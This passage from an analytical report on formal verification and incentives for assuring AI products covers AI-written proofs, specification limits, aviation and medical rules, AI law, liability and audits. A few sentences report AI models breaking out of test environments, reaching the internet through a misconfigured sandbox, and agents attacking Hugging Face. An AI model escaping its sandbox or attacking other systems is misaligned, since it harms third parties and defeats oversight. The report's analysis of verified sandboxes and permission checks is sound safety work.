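The permission check also depends on the software that delivers its answers. In the ChatGPT leak of 2023, the language model behaved normally, but a shared connection delivered one user's data to the next user. The software lacked a simple guarantee that each answer would go only to the connection whose request produced it. That property meets all of Dodds's criteria because it describes a clear boundary, no user would dispute it, and it wouldn't change when OpenAI released a new model.

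Proving a property of the code takes more work than stating it, because the code must be right for every possible timing of requests, cancellations and replies. Amazon's model checker found a database fault that took 35 steps to trigger, so existing methods can find faults that depend on the order of events, at least in a design.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes an entire data center designed for assurance, to be used for inference, which means running a finished model. The design divides the system into strictly separate zones, with formally verified protocols for anything that passes between them. It also uses data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The design is meant to keep the model's weights and its users' data secret and free from tampering. Engineers would leave out every feature they didn't need, which would also leave less to verify.

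RAND thinks operators could build such a centre now with proven technology. It recommends these centres for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them very inconvenient. An online shop that takes orders from the public and changes its software every week could hardly work this way. The verified protocols would protect replies as they left the centre, but they wouldn't ensure that an answer about the shop's returns policy was correct.

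## Whether AI-written proofs change the cost

Nearly all the guarantees the retailer can get concern ordinary code, and until recently few firms could afford proofs even for that. If cost was the main obstacle, firms should verify more code as proofs get cheaper. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make proofs vastly cheaper. Kleppmann argued that proofs suit language models because an invented step does no harm, since the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

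Earlier models needed a lot of supervision. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed an expert as its "project manager". By September 2026, Claude needed much less help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. In 2024, mathematicians had started a multi-year project to do the same.

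### From fuzz tests to theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods startup, published a study of proofs about working software. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program odd inputs to see whether it breaks. For example, a fuzz test for a library that reads dates might pass it a string of bytes. If the library accepts the string as a date, the test writes the date out, reads it back in and checks that the two dates match. A fuzzing program runs this test on millions of strings and reports any crash or mismatch. Claude's task was to prove that no input could cause either.

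According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a check written into the code, such as the check that the two dates match. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

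The team stated this property for the machine code compiled from each test and its library. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq checked it. In a few weeks, Claude did this for 239 entry points (places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library) in 123 libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. The total is about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

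The team took its specifications from the fuzz tests, whose writers had already decided what should never happen. It could therefore skip the long conversations in which Dodds's clients tried to work out what they wanted. Some tests check for more than crashes. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists properties such as getting the original data back after encoding and decoding it, or agreeing with a reference version of the same program.

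The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs could overflow a buffer. A bug can go undetected through years of fuzzing if it appears only when eight particular bytes are in the right places, because purely random inputs would trigger it about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Real fuzzers do better because they track which inputs reach new code and build new inputs from them, but they can still miss a rare combination.

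Claude wrote patches for bugs it found, but it couldn't prove every target. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets whose code needed no changes and the specifications of targets Claude couldn't prove, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

Claude also took on two tasks with fuller specifications. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. Python has no official formal description, so the team compared the new interpreter with the usual one on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 mismatches turned out to be known edge cases.

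### What the no-crash proofs leave out

A program can exit normally after doing the wrong thing. If the retailer's order system looks up the wrong customer and returns a neighbour's address, it hasn't crashed or misused memory, and it will pass any test that doesn't check whose address it returned. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, meaning behaviour that breaks the implicit rules of how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools look for. In the 2023 ChatGPT leak, the software similarly kept working while it showed people's data to strangers.

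The theorems also describe a simplified computer. Each program runs in a single thread, with all its libraries built in and a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux. The proofs don't cover hardware faults, or programs that run several threads at once or load libraries as they start, as real programs often do. They also cover only the parts of each library that the chosen tests exercise.

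RISC-V is much less common in commercial use than x86, the processor design in most PCs and many servers. If a firm compiles one of these libraries for x86, the machine code changes and the proof no longer applies, although the bug fixes still help. This limit may not last. A week after Anthropic's study, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof that covers an x86 Linux program from start to finish. The two firms behind it combined frontier models with expert guidance.

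Keles points out that proving things about machine code avoids the need to trust the compiler or model every programming language separately. But the proof still depends on models of the processor and of Linux, which can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard mathematical model of the RISC-V processor.

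### How much cheaper the proofs are

A proof's length used to be a fair guide to its cost because people wrote every line. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives another example, the verified C compiler CompCert, whose handwritten proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

| Verified software | Who wrote the proof | Length of proof | Lines of proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
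| CompCert compiler | People | 8 times the compiler | 8 per line of code |
| seL4 kernel | People | 200,000 lines | About 23 per line of C |
| xv6 kernel | AI agents | 1.6 million lines | About 240 per line of code, or 183 per machine instruction |
| A typical program in Anthropic's study | Claude | About 600,000 lines | About 33 per machine instruction |

The xv6 kernel is slightly smaller than seL4, but its proof is eight times as long. One reason is that the xv6 proof covers everything from the machine code to the programs that run on the kernel. Another is probably that there is little reason for agents to keep a proof short when no person has to read it. Proof length is therefore no longer a good measure of labour.

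Anthropic's study has 15 authors. If "a few weeks" means four, and all 15 worked on nothing else, the work took a little over one person-year, compared with about 20 for the seL4 proof. This rough estimate leaves out computing costs and any earlier work on the tools. The seL4 team also proved something much stronger, that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The figures support the claim that AI has made proofs much cheaper, but they aren't comparable enough to calculate by what factor.

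The computing bill may rise. Fonseca thinks AI companies are subsidising tokens, the units of text they charge for, and expects cheaper but less thorough verification methods to become attractive again if the subsidies end.

Proofs also need upkeep, which was a large part of the cost of seL4. For *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library with an AI-assisted security proof, its developer warns that a change to the specification may mean repairing two separate proofs. Memory was also a limit, since a computer with 64 GB could often run Rocq for only one agent at a time. The developer argues that no production cryptographic library should depend on one company's model to maintain its proofs, but hasn't yet tested whether open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) could maintain them instead. A firm that needs a particular supplier to repair its proofs has reason to worry about that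 supplier's prices.

### Earlier benefits and cheaper rivals

AI also seems to have weakened Dodds's main objection to hand-made proofs, that most of the benefit comes at the end. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a project to copy CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean, function by function. An agent writes each copy, tests it against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, then tries to prove properties of it. A second agent reviews the work. The project has covered only 16% of CPython, but it has already produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash the program or corrupt its memory, so a client who ran out of money at this point would still have got something useful.

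AI may also increase the need for proofs. Gavran (2026) points out in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that when agents write a program, nobody fully understands it, so the team needs another reason to trust it. A human reviewer who would once have caught a mistake may never read the code.

On the other hand, AI has made it easier to find bugs without proofs, and under Dodds's rule a proof has to be the best use of the budget. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to search for logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. If a firm can use a model to find most of the serious bugs in its code for a small fee, there are fewer left for a proof to prevent.

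Proofs still catch some bugs that this kind of search misses. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how engineers working on the Monad blockchain modelled its rules for reserve balances in Rocq before anyone had written the code. They found the first bug within weeks, while trying to prove that accounts could always pay their fees. Category Labs is reporting its own success, though, and proofs are unusually useful for a blockchain because a mistake can immediately cost its users money.

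### Proofs at Anthropic, Harmonic and Amazon

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes fixing bugs and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Race conditions are hard to find by testing because they may appear only under unusual timing. The fixes are valuable, but they don't prove that the toolkit is now correct.

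Harmonic, known for AI that proves mathematical theorems, now applies its agent Aristotle to software and hardware designs. Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Amazon's engineers did similar work by hand for RSA encryption.

Amazon engineers wrote the proved version of Cedar, the permission language, first in Dafny and later in Lean. Customers use a Rust version, and only tests check that it matches the proved one. The engineers considered running the Lean version directly but decided against it, partly because few developers know Lean and a failure would be hard to debug. Cheaper proofs could now help show that the Rust code itself matches the proved version, which would directly benefit a retailer whose permission check uses Cedar.

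These uses are mostly recent, and some come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic sells Claude, and Theorem and Harmonic sell verification. The uses show that firms now try proofs they would not have paid for in 2024, as the cost explanation predicts. They don't yet show that ordinary firms routinely buy proofs.

### Whether the difficulty has moved to the specification

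Leo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon's cloud business, thinks AI is making formal verification practical. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura explains that trusting a Lean proof requires trusting only the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks each step. A sceptic can also export the proof and run it through other checkers, two of which are verified. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate the hardest and slowest part of verification, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability.

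Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company Runtime Verification, accept that proofs are getting cheaper. They think the hard part is now writing the specification and the mathematical model of the program. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the real program or that the theorem is the one the client needed.

In an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench, researchers gave an AI tool the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The tool translated the statement into Lean but specified that *x* was a natural number, meaning 0, 1, 2 and so on. 3ˣ can then be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became a provable theorem, and any correct checker would accept a proof of it.

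The same thing could happen to the retailer. Suppose a vendor's AI proves that the agent never discloses another customer's data "provided that every record has exactly one owner". If the database assigns each gift order to two people, the assumption is false for the whole database and the theorem guarantees nothing, although the vendor can still advertise a machine-checked proof.

A theorem can also be true but too weak. *Who watches the watchers* discusses a verified compression program. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, so the theorem doesn't show that files get smaller. It also doesn't cover what happens when the program opens a damaged or malicious file that no compressor produced. A developer would have to prove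 each of these separately.

Specifications of real systems can also be wrong without any visible error. Researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines, makes those copies agree. Claude largely reproduced the specification from a well-known paper about the underlying method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

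Keles adds that readers used to rely on reputation. When a research group spent years verifying a kernel, others could assume that it hadn't proved something trivial, because its standing depended on the result and other experts had examined the work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, to far more than those experts can read. Keles would drop the phrase "formally verified" and have developers name the exact properties they proved and everything the proof assumes.

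Careful teams already let agents write proofs while people control the specifications. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes how agents wrote most of the proof scripts for a processor design. The researchers let them change intermediate steps freely, but approved every change to the agreed design or specification and reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents needed 1,595 sessions to prove 22 theorems about a decompression library, while people kept control of the models and specifications.

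These projects suggest that both sides are largely right. The difficulty has moved from writing proofs to checking definitions, but reading 500 lines of definitions takes far less work than writing a proof by hand. The remaining dispute is over how much software has a specification that short and clear. "Does not crash" suits every library in Anthropic's study, and its meaning is clear without consulting the client. The retailer must make some decisions to specify a permission check, but it can write them down in a page or two. There is no comparably short and clear specification for a helpful chatbot.

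The optimists would be wrong if proofs stayed cheap for several years and ordinary firms still didn't use them. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, expects this to happen unless working engineers learn that proofs are possible and become comfortable asking for them. The optimists would also be wrong if verified products kept failing in the ways their proofs were supposed to exclude. Tolmach and Klaus would be wrong if AI could turn a vague request into a faithful specification without expert review. A rise in that 46% to nearly 100%, on systems that no textbook describes, would be good evidence that it can. Models have improved fast enough at proofs that such a rise could happen, at least for programs whose behaviour researchers can test, but it would not settle what the client wants in cases the client has never considered.

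### How much of this reaches AI products

These proofs are about written code, not what a trained network will do, so in an AI product they can apply only to the software around the network.

Fonseca describes a startup, SF-Tensor, that is formalising PTX, Nvidia's low-level language for graphics chips, to prove that the fast routines on those chips are correct. TorchLean assumes that such routines are correct, so these proofs could fill one of the main gaps between the network as specified and the network that runs. They would help with faults like Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug, but a model can still give a bad answer when every routine computes correctly.

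Theorem and Anthropic have also proved that a sandbox built on xv6 isolates what runs inside it. A sandbox with such a proof is worth having after a year in which models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, but it still has to be set up correctly. Anthropic's models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured the test, and a proof about the sandbox would have prevented that only if it covered the network settings.

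*What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, Nvidia, 2026) applies them to changes in the permissions of long-running agents. An agent that works for days may keep asking for access to new files and services, and people can't review each request carefully. A solver can check whether a proposed change stays inside limits that a person has already approved. For the retailer, this could stop an agent that asks for one delivery record from getting access to all of them.

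Cheaper proofs could change the decision of the hypothetical developer who faced $2 million of verification work and an eight-week delay. Suppose AI cuts the work to $500,000 and the delay to two weeks, so that verification costs $2.5 million in total. If it still reduces the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 1%, it gains the firm $4 million and is now worth buying, even without a new law or a change in what buyers will pay for. But if most of the risk comes from the network's behaviour, and proofs about the code reduce the chance only from 5% to 4%, the gain is $1 million and the firm will still release the product unverified.

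How much cheaper proofs help depends on the product. The retailer worries most about a leak, which depends mostly on permissions, caches and connections, so cheaper proofs could help it considerably. For a company that sells medical advice from a chatbot, most of the risk is in the answers, so cheaper proofs would probably help less.

AI-written proofs probably won't make the network itself much easier to verify. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who co-wrote Anthropic's study, had earlier proved minimum accuracies for tiny transformers, so they know both problems well. Labour was only part of the difficulty in that earlier work. An AI that writes proofs quickly still has to handle a number of cases that can double with each undecided ReLU, and someone still has to define a good answer. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* makes a similarly limited case when it urges donors to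 pay for verification of banking, energy and messaging software. It expects formal methods to reduce the short-term danger from AI-assisted hacking, but does not claim that they solve AI safety in general.

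## Whether rules and liability raise verification effort

Governments can also give companies a reason to verify their products, by requiring evidence before a product goes on sale or by holding its manufacturer liable for the harm it causes. If weak incentives are the main reason AI companies prove so little about their products, firms in strictly regulated industries should prove more. Aircraft makers do, but that could equally be because flight software is far easier to specify than a chatbot.

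### How aircraft makers get credit for proofs

Regulators judge airliner software against the DO-178C standard. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that verification can cost up to seven times as much as other development work. A proof that replaces some of the tests can therefore save a lot of money. Dodds's manufacturer wanted similar savings on its millions of compliance tests.

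Under DO-178B, the 1992 version of the aircraft software standard, engineers could add proofs to their tests but had to negotiate with regulators before leaving any tests out. Aircraft software kept getting more complex, and *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) lists growing discomfort with the limits of testing as one likely reason for the 2005 decision to set up a formal methods group. The formal methods supplement, DO-333, explains how proofs can replace tests. It accompanies DO-178C, which came out in late 2011.

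When engineers test a program, they measure which parts of the code their tests ran. If a part never runs, they may have missed a test or a requirement, or the code may not belong there. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 has four other checks. The examples below use an invented cockpit alarm that should sound below 1,000 feet.

| Check | What engineers must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof, and every assumption has a justification | The proof assumes that the altimeter never reads above 60,000 feet |
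| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input | "Sound below 1,000 feet, stay silent above 1,000 feet" leaves out exactly 1,000 feet |
| Dataflow | Each output depends only on the intended inputs | Cabin temperature can't affect the alarm |
| Extraneous | All the code serves some requirement | A reviewer finds an old demonstration mode that nobody removed |

The completeness check can't find a requirement that nobody thought of. Engineers can prove that their rules cover every altitude and still not realise that the alarm should also depend on whether the landing gear is down.

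Airbus uses proofs for small units of code. An engineer specifies in logic what each function must do, another step produces the function in C, and a proof tool checks that the C code meets the specification. The engineers also have to check that the compiler preserves what they proved about the C code. Even with this extra work, the proofs take less effort than the unit tests they replaced on parts of the A380, the A350 and the military A400M, largely because the proofs make maintenance easier.

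Formal proofs saved Dassault no labor on the first release of its flight-control software and about a person-month on each later one. Its engineers wanted to prove that abnormal inputs couldn't break a few hundred conditions in the software, which flies Falcon business jets. Setting up the proofs took about a person-month, as did checking the conditions by hand. But engineers had to repeat the manual check for every release, whereas they could rerun most of the proofs automatically.

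Airbus began bringing proof tools into its avionics work in 2001, according to Souyris, Wiels and colleagues in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. DO-333, the standard that gave credit for proofs, came ten years later, so Airbus didn't need that credit to start. It probably did need the standard that required so many tests, because otherwise its proofs would have had little to replace.

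DO-333 permits the use of formal methods, but permission alone wasn't expected to be enough for every company. In 2012 NASA commissioned worked examples to show companies and regulators how to use DO-333. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system and sets out the evidence each produces.

### Neural networks on aircraft

DO-178C is a poor fit for neural networks. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, so engineers learn something from which branches their tests reached. A simple network does the same multiplications and additions whatever the input, so a single test can run all of its code. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that complete coverage is therefore too easy to achieve and can't reveal unintended behaviour. Engineers also can't trace a parameter back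 to a requirement, as they must for a line of code, because no engineer chose its value.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their training data represent those conditions. They should also show that the network handles new inputs and small disturbances well, then monitor its performance in service. The effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the output. If someone independently checks everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need approval.

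Much of this is still a draft. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and published further draft guidance in June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the 2025 proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but leaves generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, for later. The industry's own standard for machine learning, ED-324, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of December 31.

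Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft systems where Cofer works, has studied how much of the evidence neural-network verifiers can supply. In a joint project that EASA published in April 2023, Collins and EASA examined a network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last, so that mechanics can plan maintenance. Formal methods helped them check that small changes in the inputs didn't cause large changes in the estimate, and that the network behaved as intended. They also concluded that the tools needed more development before they could handle larger networks.

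Cofer describes a more worrying result from Boeing's collision-avoidance network. The verifier Marabou confirmed that the network always turned the aircraft away from another within 2,750 metres flying in the same direction. But it found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Engineers could look for this failure because "turn away" is a simple condition on a few numbers.

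A verifier can also find failures that would never happen. Engineers usually describe the operating conditions by giving each input its own range. If a network takes altitudes from 0 to 40,000 feet and temperatures from −60°C to 40°C, these ranges include 40°C at 40,000 feet, which no aircraft will meet. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu suggests using the smallest convex shape (one without dents or holes) that contains the training data. This shape excludes many of the impossible combinations, and existing verifiers can work with it.

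In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) found a way to make a neural network exactly right for every situation listed in a table. They worked with simplified versions of a new collision-avoidance system that stores its correct advice in an enormous table. Even a heavily reduced table for the real system would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while the latest versions of one common flight computer have 512 megabytes. A small network can reproduce most of such a table. Engineers run the network on every entry and save the correct answer wherever it makes a mistake. In flight, the program checks these saved exceptions first and uses the network only if it finds no match. A table with a million entries and a network that is 97% accurate would require 30,000 saved exceptions.

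Christensen and colleagues' networks got at least 97% of the table's entries right. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The guarantee covers every point in the table but not the situations between those points. It also depends on having a table, because the table is a complete specification. The tables for the full system are up to 10,000 times larger.

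Nobody has a table that lists the right answer for every possible photograph of a runway. Cofer thinks that a network with a few numerical inputs could meet the requirements even at level A, but that complex networks, such as those that interpret images, can't yet. Christensen and colleagues report that machine learning has fitted the conventional standards only up to level C, in selected uses such as reading runway signs. So far, strict rules have kept vision networks out of the most critical jobs and haven't led anyone to prove that one is safe enough for them.

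### Cars and medical devices

Car makers use the ISO 26262 standard, which has four risk levels from A to D. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) report in *Formal Methods* that the standard recommends formal verification at levels C and D but doesn't strictly enforce it, and that some suppliers verify parts of their software. Fink notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a newer standard for AI in cars, also recommends formal methods for high-risk systems.

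Brake software and flight-control software both turn sensor readings into physical movements, so they should be about equally easy to specify. If car makers prove much less about their software than aircraft makers do, the weaker rules for cars are a likely reason. But there are no good figures on how much each industry proves, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Medical devices show that official approval doesn't guarantee strong evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise many AI products, such as programs that look for tumours in scans, before doctors can use them. Most reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This usually doesn't require a clinical trial.

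*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examines the clinical evidence behind 521 authorised AI devices. It found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%), and only 22 had been through a randomised trial. The makers may have given the FDA unpublished data, but hospitals choosing between devices can't see it.

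*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examines recalls among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty devices accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been tested in a clinical trial.

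Most AI devices have not been tested in a trial, so most recalled devices would lack one even if trials made no difference. Comparing the recall rates of similar devices with and without trials would be a better test of whether trials prevent recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason, which would fit the market explanation. But publicly traded companies may also sell more units, which would make faults in their devices more likely to be found.

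### What the law requires of general-purpose AI

None of the main European or American rules requires the developer of a general-purpose model to formally prove anything about it. The evidence they call for is mainly tests, risk assessments and reports.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

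The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy and robustness. These duties were set to start on August 2, 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Niestadt (2026) reported in February that the EU's member states had agreed on their position and that the European Parliament was expected to vote on its own in March. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* forecast adoption by the end of 2026. Unless the postponement took effect first, the duties have applied since August 2.

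The retailer's customer-service agent isn't on the high-risk list. Its main duty under the Act is to tell shoppers they are talking to an AI.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

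| Rule | Status on December 5, 2026 | Evidence required | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Evaluations, adversarial tests, risk assessments, incident reports | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Due August 2, 2026, with a proposed delay to 2027 and 2028 | Risk management, technical records, accuracy and robustness tests | For most listed uses, the developer |
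| California's SB 53 | Binding | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's | State officials |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Early government access to some models | Federal agencies |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Auditors the companies hire |

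Under SB 53, a developer writes the framework that it then has to follow. Breaking a promise in the framework is a violation, which gives the law some force, but it also means that the more a developer promises, the more legal risk it takes. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The federal measures are weaker. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, sets up a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to models that pass a secret threshold, before trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

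The White House Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. The companies will also choose their own auditors, which risks repeating the problem Anderson saw with the Common Criteria.

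### Paying for harm

Under liability law, a developer can decide how to make a product safe but may have to pay if the product hurts someone. In theory, this leads the developer to choose the cheapest effective precaution.

New EU product liability rules apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms and conditions.

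An ordinary customer could still find it very hard to prove that an AI product was defective, so the rules shift some of the burden to the maker. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the case is too technically complex for the customer to prove a defect, the court can presume one that seems likely. A maker with good records of what it checked is much better able to rebut these presumptions.

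In most EU countries, a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI-written proofs may weaken this defence for ordinary code. A maker will struggle to argue that a fatal bug in its permission check was undiscoverable if a widely available tool could have found it. The defence will probably remain stronger for the behaviour of a large neural network, which nobody knows how to verify.

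The rules cover death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. They don't cover a breach of privacy alone. If the retailer's agent tells a customer how to take the guard off a shredder and the customer loses a finger, the new rules could apply. If the agent gives a stranger the customer's address, the customer would have to rely on data-protection law. The new rules therefore give the retailer little extra incentive to prevent privacy breaches, the failure it fears most.

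Courts can also hold a company to what its chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal found the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. A payment of that size wouldn't justify much verification unless thousands of customers received the same wrong answer.

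A much larger case began on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Under a separate California law in force since January, a defendant can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

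American courts sometimes decide whether someone was negligent by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. By that test, the hypothetical developer was negligent to skip $10 million of verification that would have saved society $20 million. It would then owe the people it harmed much more than it had planned for. But a court can apply the test only if someone can estimate how much the precaution would have reduced the risk, and for a new AI system those estimates may be little better than guesses.

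California's suit is too recent to show whether liability changes what developers do. Two days after the state sued, OpenAI announced that it had added safety cases to its risk management, but it had been working towards them since September. The attack itself is more likely than the suit to have prompted the change.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can strengthen or weaken these incentives. An insurer that charges less for a well-tested product gives the maker an immediate reason to test it. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the maker has less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes.

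Some insurers want the option not to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

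An insurance exclusion makes a large company bear its own losses, which should make it more careful. The effect is weaker for a small retailer. If a serious failure would cost $20 million and the retailer is worth $1 million, it can lose only $1 million, so it has little financial reason to prevent the other $19 million of harm. Without insurance, the victims might not be compensated for that $19 million.

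A few newer firms sell insurance for AI products. One of them, AIUC, has written a standard for AI agents and links its insurance to an audit against that standard. This could help a retailer that has neither the access nor the expertise to audit its AI supplier. But insurers usually set prices from long records of past claims, and agents are too new to have produced many. An insurer that can't tell which checks reduce losses may reward the ones that are easiest to document.

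### Proposals for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits. They range from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous access with methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If companies reported the level, buyers could judge how much to rely on an audit, which they can't do if they know only that one took place.

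Others disagree about who should do the auditing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading developers, that would test models they volunteer up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would put the testing inside the institutions being tested. He wants US government evaluators to work alongside developers' own teams, and regrets that the federal safety effort he helped set up in 2023 lacked the money and access to do this. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess.

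Requiring certification before release would be stricter still. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, reports that some of the people the agency consulted strongly supported licensing high-risk models. Others feared that licensing would protect large companies from new competitors, since startups can less easily afford a long approval process.

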